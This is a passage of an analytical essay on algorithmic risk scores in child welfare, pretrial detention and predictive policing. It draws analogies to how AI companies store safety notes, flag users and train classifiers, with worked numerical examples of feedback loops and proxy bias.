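The Allegheny data record what screeners decided but not what they said to each other. Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The county chose at random which teams could see the scores. Those teams were supposed to look at the score only after their first discussion of a report. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation.

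The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and found the middle of the scale unhelpful. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The teams accepted scores that agreed with their decisions, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. This weakens human review, because a wrong score that matches a reviewer's own mistake will pass unnoticed.

When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away. They complained that a score built on history could miss a recent crisis, such as a divorce that had led a parent to drink. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The transcripts don't cover what happened to the children afterwards, so we can't tell whether the team was right to dismiss the report.

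Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert the colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child. Both changes led to more scrutiny. Two cases are far too few to show that scores push scrutiny only upward, but a larger trial in the same county also found that access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may have worried more about missing a child in danger.

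Overall, the researchers found no significant link between the scores and the teams' decisions. The study covered an early period in one county, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Teams may rely on a score more after using it for years.

A tool that teams mostly ignore can do little harm or good. The randomised trial in another Colorado county shows that workers can use a score without simply following it. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score protected children better and treated groups more fairly than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because letting the score decide would have been illegal and impractical. The teams knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score left out, and the benefits were concentrated in the more complicated reports.

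### A stored note with no reviewer

The workers who corrected or resisted scores had evidence independent of the score, time to examine it and authority to act on it. An assistant that reads a stored note and answers within seconds may have none of these. None of the child-welfare studies involved an assistant, so what follows is an inference from how the two systems work.

A crime novelist's safety summary might describe a murder plot but omit the words "for a novel". If the novelist later asks how long a body takes to cool, and the assistant has only the summary and the question, the question will seem to confirm the summary. A screener in Allegheny could open the records behind a suspicious score, and the assistant would need something similar, such as access to the original conversation. The company would then have to keep private conversations for longer, which would reduce the privacy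 of every user with a summary.

A model can read a long conversation in seconds, but checking the source for every request would be expensive. A company could follow the order of work used in Allegheny. The model would judge the request first without the note and then with it, and would look up the original conversation only if the two judgments differed. The original would reveal the words missing in the novelist's case. It would also confirm that the man who asked when the pub closes had earlier threatened his brother-in-law. The method would not help the toxicologist if the original conversation never mentioned the poison centre.

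The assistant also needs permission to override a risk flag. In Allegheny, screeners and supervisors dismissed about a third of the cases that carried a mandatory flag. If an account-level check blocks an answer after the model has written it, the model cannot overrule the check, even if it judges the request harmless. OpenAI's human reviewers can dismiss a flag when they assess an account for a ban or a police referral, but they do not review each ordinary answer that a note has changed. The novelist can explain the mistake, but the assistant cannot verify the explanation the way a caseworker can by visiting a house.

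Losing information is also riskier without a reviewer. When the fault erased a family's history from the Allegheny score, screeners could still find that history in the county's database. If an assistant's only note about a threat expires and the original conversation is gone, the assistant has no record left to check.

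## Pretrial risk scores: when an arrest stands in for a crime

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether that person goes home or waits in jail for trial. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) puts the number of people who reach this stage at about 11 million a year. In many places the hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes. A judge with one minute has to rely much more on the file than an Allegheny screener with half an hour.

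The judge weighs a legally innocent person's liberty against the chance that they will miss court or commit a crime. Of the felony defendants released in the 75 largest counties in 2009, 17% missed a hearing, and police rearrested 16% within a year. But about one in five of the felony defendants detained in those counties later had their charges dismissed or were acquitted.

A pretrial score estimates these risks from a defendant's record. Its developers train it on arrests because no one knows every crime that released people commit. An arrest depends on what the person did, but also on whether anyone called the police, whether officers were nearby and what they decided to do. Like a foster placement in Allegheny, an arrest is partly the institution's own decision.

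### How the Public Safety Assessment works

More than 40 jurisdictions had adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by 2020. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that Arnold Ventures, a foundation-backed organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists its nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The PSA does not use race or neighbourhood.

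The judge receives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from combining the three and requires each report to show the nine factors used to calculate them, so a judge can see more than the Allegheny screeners could. A local policy matches the scores to release conditions such as phone check-ins, but the judge may depart from it.

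Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) counts recent missed court dates more heavily than old ones. On its scale for missing court, one missed date in the past two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. Older missed dates add 1 point in total, however many there are. A 30-year-old who missed two hearings last year and has no other record scores 4 out of 6. Once both are more than two years old, the score falls to 2 out of 6. Missed dates never stop counting entirely, but they count for less over time, unlike the "ever in jail" feature in Allegheny. Convictions keep their full weight unless a court overturns or expunges them, whether or not they still predict anything.

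Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed court date counts even if the court later dismissed the case, if no record shows that the summons arrived, or if the person says they were in hospital. Someone who misses one morning in court when two separate cases are scheduled has missed two dates, and gets 4 points instead of 2. Staff can pass the explanation to the judge but can't change the score. This keeps scoring consistent, since staff have no time to check hospital records, but it leaves the correction to a judge who may have only a minute for the case.

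### Who gets arrested for violence

The usual worry about arrests is that police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct. There is ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop. Researchers have therefore often tested risk scores against arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether those arrests are a fair measure of violence.

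They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents between 2007 and 2016, from 16 states that reported all their crime data to an FBI database. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records describe the offender even when police made no arrest, so the researchers could work out how often an offence led to one:

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
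|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police in Tennessee arrested Black offenders less often than White offenders, the opposite of what most people would expect, and much of the gap comes from geography. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black offenders accounted for 89% of the Memphis cases and 57% of the Nashville-area ones. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis.

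Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Departments may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police after years of heavy-handed treatment may be less willing to help them. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, even the direction of the racial difference depended on which incidents they included.

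Suppose two men each commit one assault while awaiting trial, one in Memphis and one in Nashville. At these rates, the Nashville man is about twice as likely to be arrested, so a score trained on arrests in both cities would tend to overestimate the risk from people like him and underestimate the risk from people like the Memphis man. It would also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, because police arrest so few of them. Arrest data can therefore understate the danger from some Black defendants and overstate it from others, depending on the offence and the place, and no single adjustment for race would fix both errors.

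These rates also leave out crimes that never reach the police. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent incidents.

### Charges that officers book and prosecutors drop

Police decisions also affect the information used in a score. When officers bring someone to jail, they choose the booking charge, the alleged offence that justifies holding the person. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book its owner for three. In San Francisco, staff produce the PSA report within 24 hours, before prosecutors finish reviewing the charges, which takes about 48. Waiting for that review would keep everyone in jail longer, including the low-risk people whom the score is supposed to get out quickly.

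Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how unproven charges affect the tool's recommendations. They matched 1,916 PSA reports from a San Francisco pilot in 2016 and 2017 to court records, and wrote software that reproduced 97% of the original recommendations. They then reran it using only the charges that ended in a conviction. In 27% of finished cases, charges without a conviction had made the recommendation stricter.

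| | Using booking charges | Using only charges that led to conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "release not recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

Much of the increase came from rules applied in addition to the scores. Under the city's policy at the time, a booking for robbery or murder automatically led to "release not recommended", whatever the person's record. The two scores, which run from 1 to 6, don't use the booking charge. A company could make the same mistake with a carefully tested classifier if it added a rule that any flag mentioning weapons locks the account.

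Unproven charges triggered the automatic rule for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, but they made the final recommendation stricter about equally often in both groups. This similarity is less reassuring than it sounds because more Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level, so an inflated charge had less room to make the recommendation stricter.

The 27% could be too high as a measure of false charges, because prosecutors drop true charges in plea bargains and some guilty people win acquittals. It could also be too low, because a person may plead guilty to an inflated charge, which would then count as proven. The public defender's office, where Boudin worked, supplied the reports, but anyone with the same data could repeat the calculation.

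The newer version of the PSA treats the automatic rules as guidance. Under the 2022 manual, staff are also supposed to update a report if prosecutors change a violent charge to a nonviolent one. By then, the person may already have spent days in jail. San Francisco spent over $3.2 million in 2014 and 2015 on jailing people whom prosecutors never charged or whose charges were later dropped, according to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020).

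### What judges do with the scores

A strict recommendation does no harm if the judge ignores it. In the first randomised trial of the PSA, judges received the scores in some cases and not in others (Imai and Jiang, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The scores made little overall difference to their decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial to compare judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations on whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Judges agreed with the recommendation in most cases. When they disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. Seeing the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judges. The trial can't measure the full effect on detention, because some people pay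 cash bail and go home, while others stay in jail for other reasons.

Judges who can override a score won't necessarily correct its biases. In Allegheny, screeners who disagreed with the score seem to have narrowed the racial gap. But *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured White defendants and punished Black and Latino ones. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that scores could reduce crime, jail populations and racial inequality together. Those gains would depend on judges following the score at least when it is more accurate than they are, and the trial suggests that it is hard to get them to do so.

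Practical matters influence judges too. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews about a sentencing score that recommended a detailed background report for some defendants, including low-risk ones. The report can take 60 days or more, so following the recommendation could have kept low-risk people in jail. One judge worried about racial bias in the score but thought courts should use it because it was science.

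### How detention changes the record

People who wait for trial in jail are convicted more often than people who wait at home. This doesn't by itself show that detention leads to convictions, since judges try to detain those with the strongest cases against them or the worst records. To isolate the effect of detention, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the fact that courts assigned bail judges almost at random. Some judges detain more people than others, so similar defendants can have different chances of going home depending on which judge they get.

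The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) covered over 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. It found that pretrial release reduced the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mainly by reducing the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points. A person in jail may accept a plea deal just to get out, which someone waiting at home has no need to do.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Megan Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* used similar differences between magistrates in Philadelphia and found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, in a population where 49% were convicted. Both studies include Philadelphia at about the same time, so differences between cities can't fully explain the gap between their estimates. The method works best if a strict judge is strict with everyone. If a judge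 is hard on drug cases but easy on theft, the estimate can be off.

In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) studied hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, where more than half of misdemeanour defendants stayed in jail before trial. They compared people with the same bail amount and similar charges, backgrounds and criminal histories. As a check, they also used the timing of arrests, which affects how easily people can get bail money, and found very similar results.

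In their 2016 draft, Heaton and colleagues estimated that detained people were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail. Eighteen months after the bail hearing, detention was associated with 30% more new felonies and 20% more new misdemeanours. Losing a job or a home because of a few weeks in jail could plausibly cause such an increase.

But Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention had no net effect on future crime. The two results may be compatible, because detention could prevent crimes while people are held and lead to as many more after their release, and the Harris County study covered only minor cases. Both studies measure later crime through official records, so they can't entirely separate a change in behaviour from a change in how police and prosecutors treat someone who now has a conviction.

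The PSA's rules turn detention into a higher score. Suppose a 30-year-old with no record spends three weeks in jail on a shoplifting charge, then pleads guilty in return for a 21-day sentence of time served and release that day. The scoring manual counts a time-served sentence of at least 14 days as an earlier sentence to incarceration. At the next arrest, the conviction adds 1 point and the sentence adds 2, whether or not the person stole anything, so the new-arrest score is 3. If the person had gone home after the first arrest and the court had dismissed the charge, the score would be 1.

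Some links in this chain have much better evidence than others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unproven charges make recommendations stricter | Measured in San Francisco |
| The score changes the judge's decision | Tested in a randomised trial, with little overall effect |
| Detention makes a conviction more likely | Measured in Philadelphia, Miami and Harris County |
| A conviction raises later scores | Follows from the PSA's scoring rules |
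| Detention increases later offending | The studies disagree |
| One inflated score leads to another years later | Inferred by joining the other links |

An inflated recommendation may only slightly raise any one person's chance of conviction. If it caused detention in 5% of cases (an invented figure) and detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, then 10,000 inflated recommendations would lead to about 70 extra convictions, or 0.7%. Each of those 70 people would start their next case with a worse score.

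Detention also hides mistakes. If a judge releases someone with a high score and nothing happens, the court learns that this person was safe to release, but it can't learn this about someone it detains. Courts can test a score only on the people they release, so a court that detains too many people collects less evidence of its error.

### When more data makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that using all the available information can make a risk score worse when it is trained to predict a proxy, such as arrest, instead of crime itself.

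In this invented example, police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and for one in ten in a quiet one. Ann and Bob each have one arrest from last year. Ann lives in the heavily policed neighbourhood and probably committed about 2 offences, while Bob, in the quiet one, probably committed about 10. Suppose the average is 4 and both move halfway towards it this year:

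| | Ann (heavily policed) | Bob (quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 1 | 1 |
| Likely offences last year | 2 | 10 |
| Expected offences this year | 3 | 7 |
| Expected arrests this year | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A score based only on past arrests would rate Ann and Bob the same. If the score also included their neighbourhoods, it would predict arrests better but rate Ann as about twice as risky as Bob, even though Bob commits more than twice as many offences.

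Developers should leave a piece of information out of a risk score if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Formally, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the extra information and X everything the score already uses. If Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs, and the prediction is linear in Z, then the average squared error for Y is no larger without Z than with it.

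Developers can calculate only the second covariance, because they can't see Y. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from one large county, using real rearrests but simulated crimes. Adding the neighbourhood made the score worse when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest history, those arrested in heavily policed areas committed fewer new crimes. It made the score better when they assumed that those people committed sufficiently more new crimes. Because the crimes were simulated, the test can't show which assumption is true of that county.

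The paper's medical example is more convincing because the data include patients' later health. Hospitals wanted to find patients with serious needs, but the scores predicted future spending. A model with 128 predictors found more high-need patients than one with 150 at every programme size tested, and it enrolled more Black patients. The larger model also used past costs and demographic details, which helped it identify patients who would be expensive rather than those who were sick.

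More information still helps when the errors in a proxy are independent random noise. Leaving neighbourhood out of the PSA makes sense if policing is uneven, but the Memphis and Nashville figures show that geography still influences the arrests used to build a score.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones, so ProPublica called the score biased. Its defenders replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, a property called calibration. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, later work proved that a score generally can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

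An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how both sides' numbers can hold:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 750, of whom 450 rearrested (60%) | 250, of whom 150 rearrested (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 250, of whom 50 rearrested (20%) | 750, of whom 150 rearrested (20%) |
| Rated high-risk among those not rearrested | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

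A judge can read "high-risk" the same way for both groups. But a person in Group A who will stay out of trouble is about four times as likely to get that label as a person in Group B who will also stay out of trouble. Which measure matters more depends on how the court uses the label. The unequal errors do little harm if the label leads to a reminder text before a hearing, but they are hard to defend if it leads to jail.

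Both sides treated rearrest as an accurate measure of whether someone had committed a new crime. If police arrest members of Group A more often for the same behaviour, some of the 500 are counted because of policing, and the scores judges see will reflect that difference even if they are perfectly calibrated.

### Refusals and bans as a kind of arrest

A past refusal or ban stands in for misuse in the same way that an arrest stands in for a crime. It records that the company's systems or staff acted, which depends partly on what the user did and partly on where the filters are most sensitive. Nobody has measured this for user risk profiles as researchers have for arrests, so the comparison is an analogy.

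Suppose the toxicologist and a bookkeeper each have three flags. The toxicologist's are much weaker evidence, because ordinary toxicology work triggers flags. But if a company trained a score to predict future flags and included each user's profession as an input, the toxicologist would get the higher risk score, because they will collect more flags. Their profession, which should excuse the flags, would count against them, much as Ann's neighbourhood counted against her.

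A company could avoid some of this by counting only the flags that a reviewer has upheld, much as the PSA counts past convictions but not past arrests. Reviewers could still make mistakes, and showing them an alarming category before they read the conversation could recreate the problem of inflated charges.

Courts can't go back and watch what a defendant did, but a company can review conversations it has kept. It can ask reviewers to judge a random sample, including both flagged and unflagged conversations, without showing them the user's history. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to collect the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. Reviewers can't know for certain what a user intended, so their judgments would be another proxy, but the earlier flags wouldn't have influenced them.

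## When scrutiny produces its own evidence

If a police force sends its patrols wherever it has recorded the most crime, it will record more crime there, because officers can log only what they are present to see. The new records then seem to justify sending patrols there again. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this loop to a model simple enough to work through by hand.

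### Two districts and an urn

A town has one police officer and two districts, North and South. An urn holds one ball for each district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that ball's district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball for that district. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

Suppose that a patrol finds a crime half the time in either district. The first five days might go like this:

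| Day | Chance of patrolling North | District drawn | Crime found? | Balls afterwards (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | North | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | North | No | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 67% | North | Yes | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 75% | South | No | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 75% | North | Yes | 4, 1 |

The officer will now patrol North on 80% of days, although the districts have equal crime. On average, 80% of new balls will then be for North too, so nothing moves the share back towards half. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the records would find the forecasts accurate.

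Early accidents also matter more than later ones. Adding a North ball to an urn with 4 and 1 raises North's share from 80% to 83%, but adding one to an urn with 400 and 100 raises it only to 80.04%. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, North's long-run share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. Whichever district has the first recorded crime has a 75% chance of getting most of the patrols in the long run. If the urn started with 100 balls for each district, the share would almost certainly settle between 40% and 60%. A long record therefore limits the effect of chance, but it also makes any unfairness already in it hard to correct.

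With equal crime, then, the loop preserves an error without making it worse on average. But suppose South has slightly more crime, so that patrols find a crime 11% of the time there and 10% of the time in North. A fair split would give South 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share eventually approaches 100%, because South's balls multiply slightly faster and the advantage compounds.

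The runaway effect can take a very long time. If we ignore luck, the number of South balls grows as the number of North balls raised to the power 11/10. Starting from one ball each, South would reach 90% of the patrols after about 35 billion recorded crimes. If South had twice as much crime as North, the power would be 2 and South would reach 90% after about 90 recorded crimes. So when two districts have nearly the same amount of crime, early luck is a much bigger practical problem than the runaway effect.

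### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues' correction makes a discovery less likely to enter the record if it comes from a heavily patrolled place. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball, and they add a new one only if the second ball names the other district. This is what happens over 1,000 patrols if North has 80% of the balls and patrols find a crime half the time (ignoring changes in the urn along the way):

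| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 800 | 200 |
| Crimes found | 400 | 100 |
| Chance of recording each one | 20% | 80% |
| Crimes recorded | 80 | 80 |

The two districts now gain balls equally fast, and North's share drifts back towards half. But the method discards 340 of the 500 crimes. The police could instead keep them all and weight each one, as survey statisticians do when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others. Each North crime would count as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each South crime as 1/0.2, or 5, for a total of 500 in each district. Neither version helps a district that gets no patrols, because it has no discoveries to keep or weight.

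Reports from the public weaken the loop because residents can call the police no matter where the officer is. Suppose reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and both follow the true crime rates, *a* in North and *b* in South. South's share of the patrols, *s*, then settles where *s* = *b*(1 + *s*) / [*b*(1 + *s*) + *a*(2 − *s*)].

| Crime rate (North, South) | Fair share for South | Long-run share, patrol discoveries only | Long-run share, half public reports |
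|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 50% | Depends on early luck | 50% |
| 10%, 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10%, 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

Public reports remove most but not all of the error. These results also depend on the assumptions that residents report crime equally readily everywhere and that officers find it at the true rate once they arrive. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if those assumptions are wrong.

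### The Oakland simulation

In a simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Assuming that people commit drug crimes where they live, Lum and Isaac estimated from public-health and census data that drug use was much more widespread.

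Ensign and colleagues ran the same data through their urn model. The area with the most police records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use differed by only about 1.6 to 1, so a fair split would have sent 61% of patrols to the first area. When the model used only patrol discoveries, the simulated police ended up sending every patrol there. With the correction, the share settled near 61%.

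In that simulation, every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round, much like a record that expires. Expiry didn't stop the feedback loop, because the new records came from the same patrols. It can even make the loop worse. Once a district's last ball disappears, no patrol goes there, so nothing can be found that would add another. The same could happen with user risk profiles. Deleting a user's old flags does little if the company still watches that account more closely than others and the watching keeps producing new flags.

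PredPol defended itself by saying that it avoids forecasting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but it accepts that the problem exists for drug crime. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and said that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the areas, The Markup (2021) reports. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have relied on the same skewed records.

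### Do families get reported because someone is watching?

Child-welfare researchers have tried to measure a similar effect, called surveillance bias, in real life. Professionals may report the families they work with more often simply because they see more of them. Some researchers have put the increase at 50% or more. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) traces that figure to a review of two small trials. In one of them, 5 of 67 families with a home visitor had a maltreatment report, compared with 1 of 44 families without one. The visitor's concerns led to three of the five reports, and the reviewers treated those three as a 150% increase over the other two.

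Larger studies found a much smaller effect. Chaffin and Bard (2006), in *Impact of Intervention Surveillance Bias on Analysis of Child Welfare Report Outcomes*, looked for children reported only by the staff of a family programme, because a staff report brings no new child to the agency's attention if a neighbour or teacher also reports that child. Among 2,618 participants in three programmes, 27% had a new report within three years, or 26% excluding those reported only by programme staff. The staff-only reports increased the number of families reported by about 6%. In a second study of 9,514 participants in a nurse-visiting programme, surveillance accounted for at most 6% of reports. The effect was strongest while families were receiving services.

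Drake and colleagues applied similar reasoning to national records of 825,763 children with a first report. If surveillance raised the number of children reported again by 50%, at least a third of those children would have new reports only from mental-health or social-service workers. Among families who had received services, the share after three years was 9%, so the increase would be under 10% even if surveillance explained every one of those cases. Their best estimate of the increase for these families was 4.5% after three months and 1.8% after three years.

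The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect* (Widom, Czaja and DuMont, 2015), which followed people whom courts had recognised as abused or neglected children around 1970, along with a matched comparison group. Among those who later admitted in interviews to maltreating their own children, 30.9% of the parents with a childhood record had been reported to child protection, compared with 15.0% of the other parents. Having a record as a childhood victim seemed to double a maltreating parent's chance of being detected decades later.

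Drake and colleagues reply that child-protection agencies don't send reports to themselves, so it is unclear how the old record would produce a new report. In their own regional data, mothers with a childhood record did not have a larger share of reports from professionals, but the test covered only 781 mothers, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Drake and colleagues suggest that mental illness or crime, which are more common after childhood maltreatment, could have brought parents with a childhood record to someone's attention. The two groups may also have admitted to different things. On one of Widom and colleagues' scales, more than half of all parents reported some neglect, a category broad enough to hide large differences in severity.

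Newer research has reopened the question. Holland, Esserman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement*, compared 4,015 families in a Connecticut programme with similar families outside it. They measured how investigated reports changed between the last six months of the programme and the six months after it. They attributed 25.6% of the investigated reports on visited families to surveillance, which means surveillance increased reports by about 34%. Only 10% of the reports in a smaller sample came directly from home visitors, so much of the estimated effect must have come through other people, such as staff at services to which the visitors referred families. The estimate could also be too high if families tended to leave the programme soon after a crisis.

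Doe, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Home Visiting and Child Welfare Involvement*, matched 8,796 first-time mothers in another programme with the same number outside it. By the child's second birthday, child protection had investigated 12.3% of the visited families and 10.1% of the others. It had confirmed maltreatment in 5.1% and 4.8% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra observation seems to have led mainly to investigations that did not confirm maltreatment. Mothers chose whether to join, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. Doe and colleagues caution that an unconfirmed investigation can still involve a child at risk.

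These results conflict less than they seem to, because Drake and colleagues studied children who had already been reported, while Doe and colleagues excluded mothers with earlier child-welfare involvement. An extra observer may add more when nobody has been paying attention to a child than when several people are already worried. But it would be wrong to treat the resulting extra reports as errors.

 

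Teachers, for example, report real cases that would otherwise go unreported. Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant (2025) found this in *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic* by using school-entry rules and school calendars to compare children who had contact with teachers to similar children who did not. An agency that ignored everything found through closer observation would miss those children.

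Child welfare also has something like the urn's public reports. Palmer, Font and colleagues (2023), in *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, followed Californian children after a first investigation for neglect. Where the records named the sources, 94% of the children reported again had a report from a different kind of source, such as a teacher after a doctor. These sources can't see each other's reports, so their concerns are partly independent. (The figure is less striking than it looks, because children who were reported again had five further reports on average, which gave a second source many chances to appear.)

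### The same loop in an AI assistant

An AI company has fewer independent sources than a child-welfare agency. Most flags come from its own classifiers, and outsiders rarely see a user's conversations. A loop there could therefore resemble the urn without public reports more than child welfare, though this is inferred from the model rather than measured.

Suppose an assistant's users include 10,000 beekeepers and 10,000 gardeners, all harmless, who all ask about pesticides. Reviewers wrongly find a violation in 2% of the accounts they read in either group. The first classifier flags 600 beekeepers and 400 gardeners because of an accident in its training data. The company reviews only those accounts, then trains the next classifier on the findings and treats every unread account as clean.

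| | Beekeepers | Gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | 600 | 400 |
| Violations wrongly found | 12 | 8 |
| Violation rate in the new training data | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Next 1,000 reviews, if shared in proportion to that rate | 600 | 400 |
| Next 1,000 reviews, if the highest scores go first | 1,000 | 0 |

If the company allocates reviews in proportion to apparent risk, the original chance imbalance persists, as in the urn model with equal crime rates. If it reviews the highest scores first and the classifier can distinguish users only by group, every review in the next round goes to a beekeeper. Reviewers then find about 20 more violations among beekeepers and none among gardeners, which looks like strong confirmation that beekeepers are riskier.

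The blind review of random accounts suggested earlier for past flags would expose this mistake too. Suppose that in the first round the company also reviews one in ten of the unflagged accounts. Each violation found this way counts as ten, because it stands for ten unflagged accounts:

| | Beekeepers | Gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged accounts reviewed | 940 | 960 |
| Violations expected among them | 18.8 | 19.2 |
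| Estimated violations among all unflagged accounts | 188 | 192 |
| Violations among flagged accounts | 12 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 200 |

The estimated rate is now 2% in both groups, so the apparent difference came from where the reviewers had looked. Chance would typically shift each total by about 40, so the company would need several rounds to be confident.

The audit can't show that all 400 estimated violations are mistakes, because the same reviewers make the same errors in both samples. It is also poor at finding rare dangers. If one user in 10,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 1,900 would include one only about one time in six, so the company would still need targeted reviews. Random audits also intrude on privacy, since staff would read the conversations of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

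No public data show whether AI companies train classifiers on what reviewers find in flagged accounts, or whether they randomly audit unflagged accounts. Anthropic's August update is a partial exception because it describes rule-based training data. Companies could publish how often reviewers find violations in flagged accounts and in randomly chosen ones without revealing anyone's conversations.

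## Experiments on assistants that remember their users

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) found in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* that when an assistant reads its own notes about users, this changes what they go on to tell it, and the new disclosures then end up in the notes. This is a feedback loop like the one with the patrols in the urn model, because the assistant's behaviour adds to the record that it later relies on. The study looked at ordinary personal details, such as a user's job or health insurance, and not at how dangerous the user is.

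### How a passing remark becomes a stored fact

The team had a language model play 300 people whose records came from a US Census Bureau survey. Each simulated user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, citizenship and disability, and held 80 conversations with an assistant about everyday requests. Four models played the assistant in separate runs. After each conversation, the model playing the assistant summarized what the user had said.

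In one version of each run, the assistant could read the earlier summaries. In the other it couldn't, but the summaries still piled up. The researchers then asked the model to guess the user's attributes from each pile:

| Model playing the assistant | Attributes guessed correctly, with memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
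| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

The gap was only five to eight points, but it generally grew with the number of conversations, and someone who uses an assistant every day would pass 80 conversations within three months. The users also wrote fewer words to the assistant with memory, so they didn't reveal more simply by writing more.

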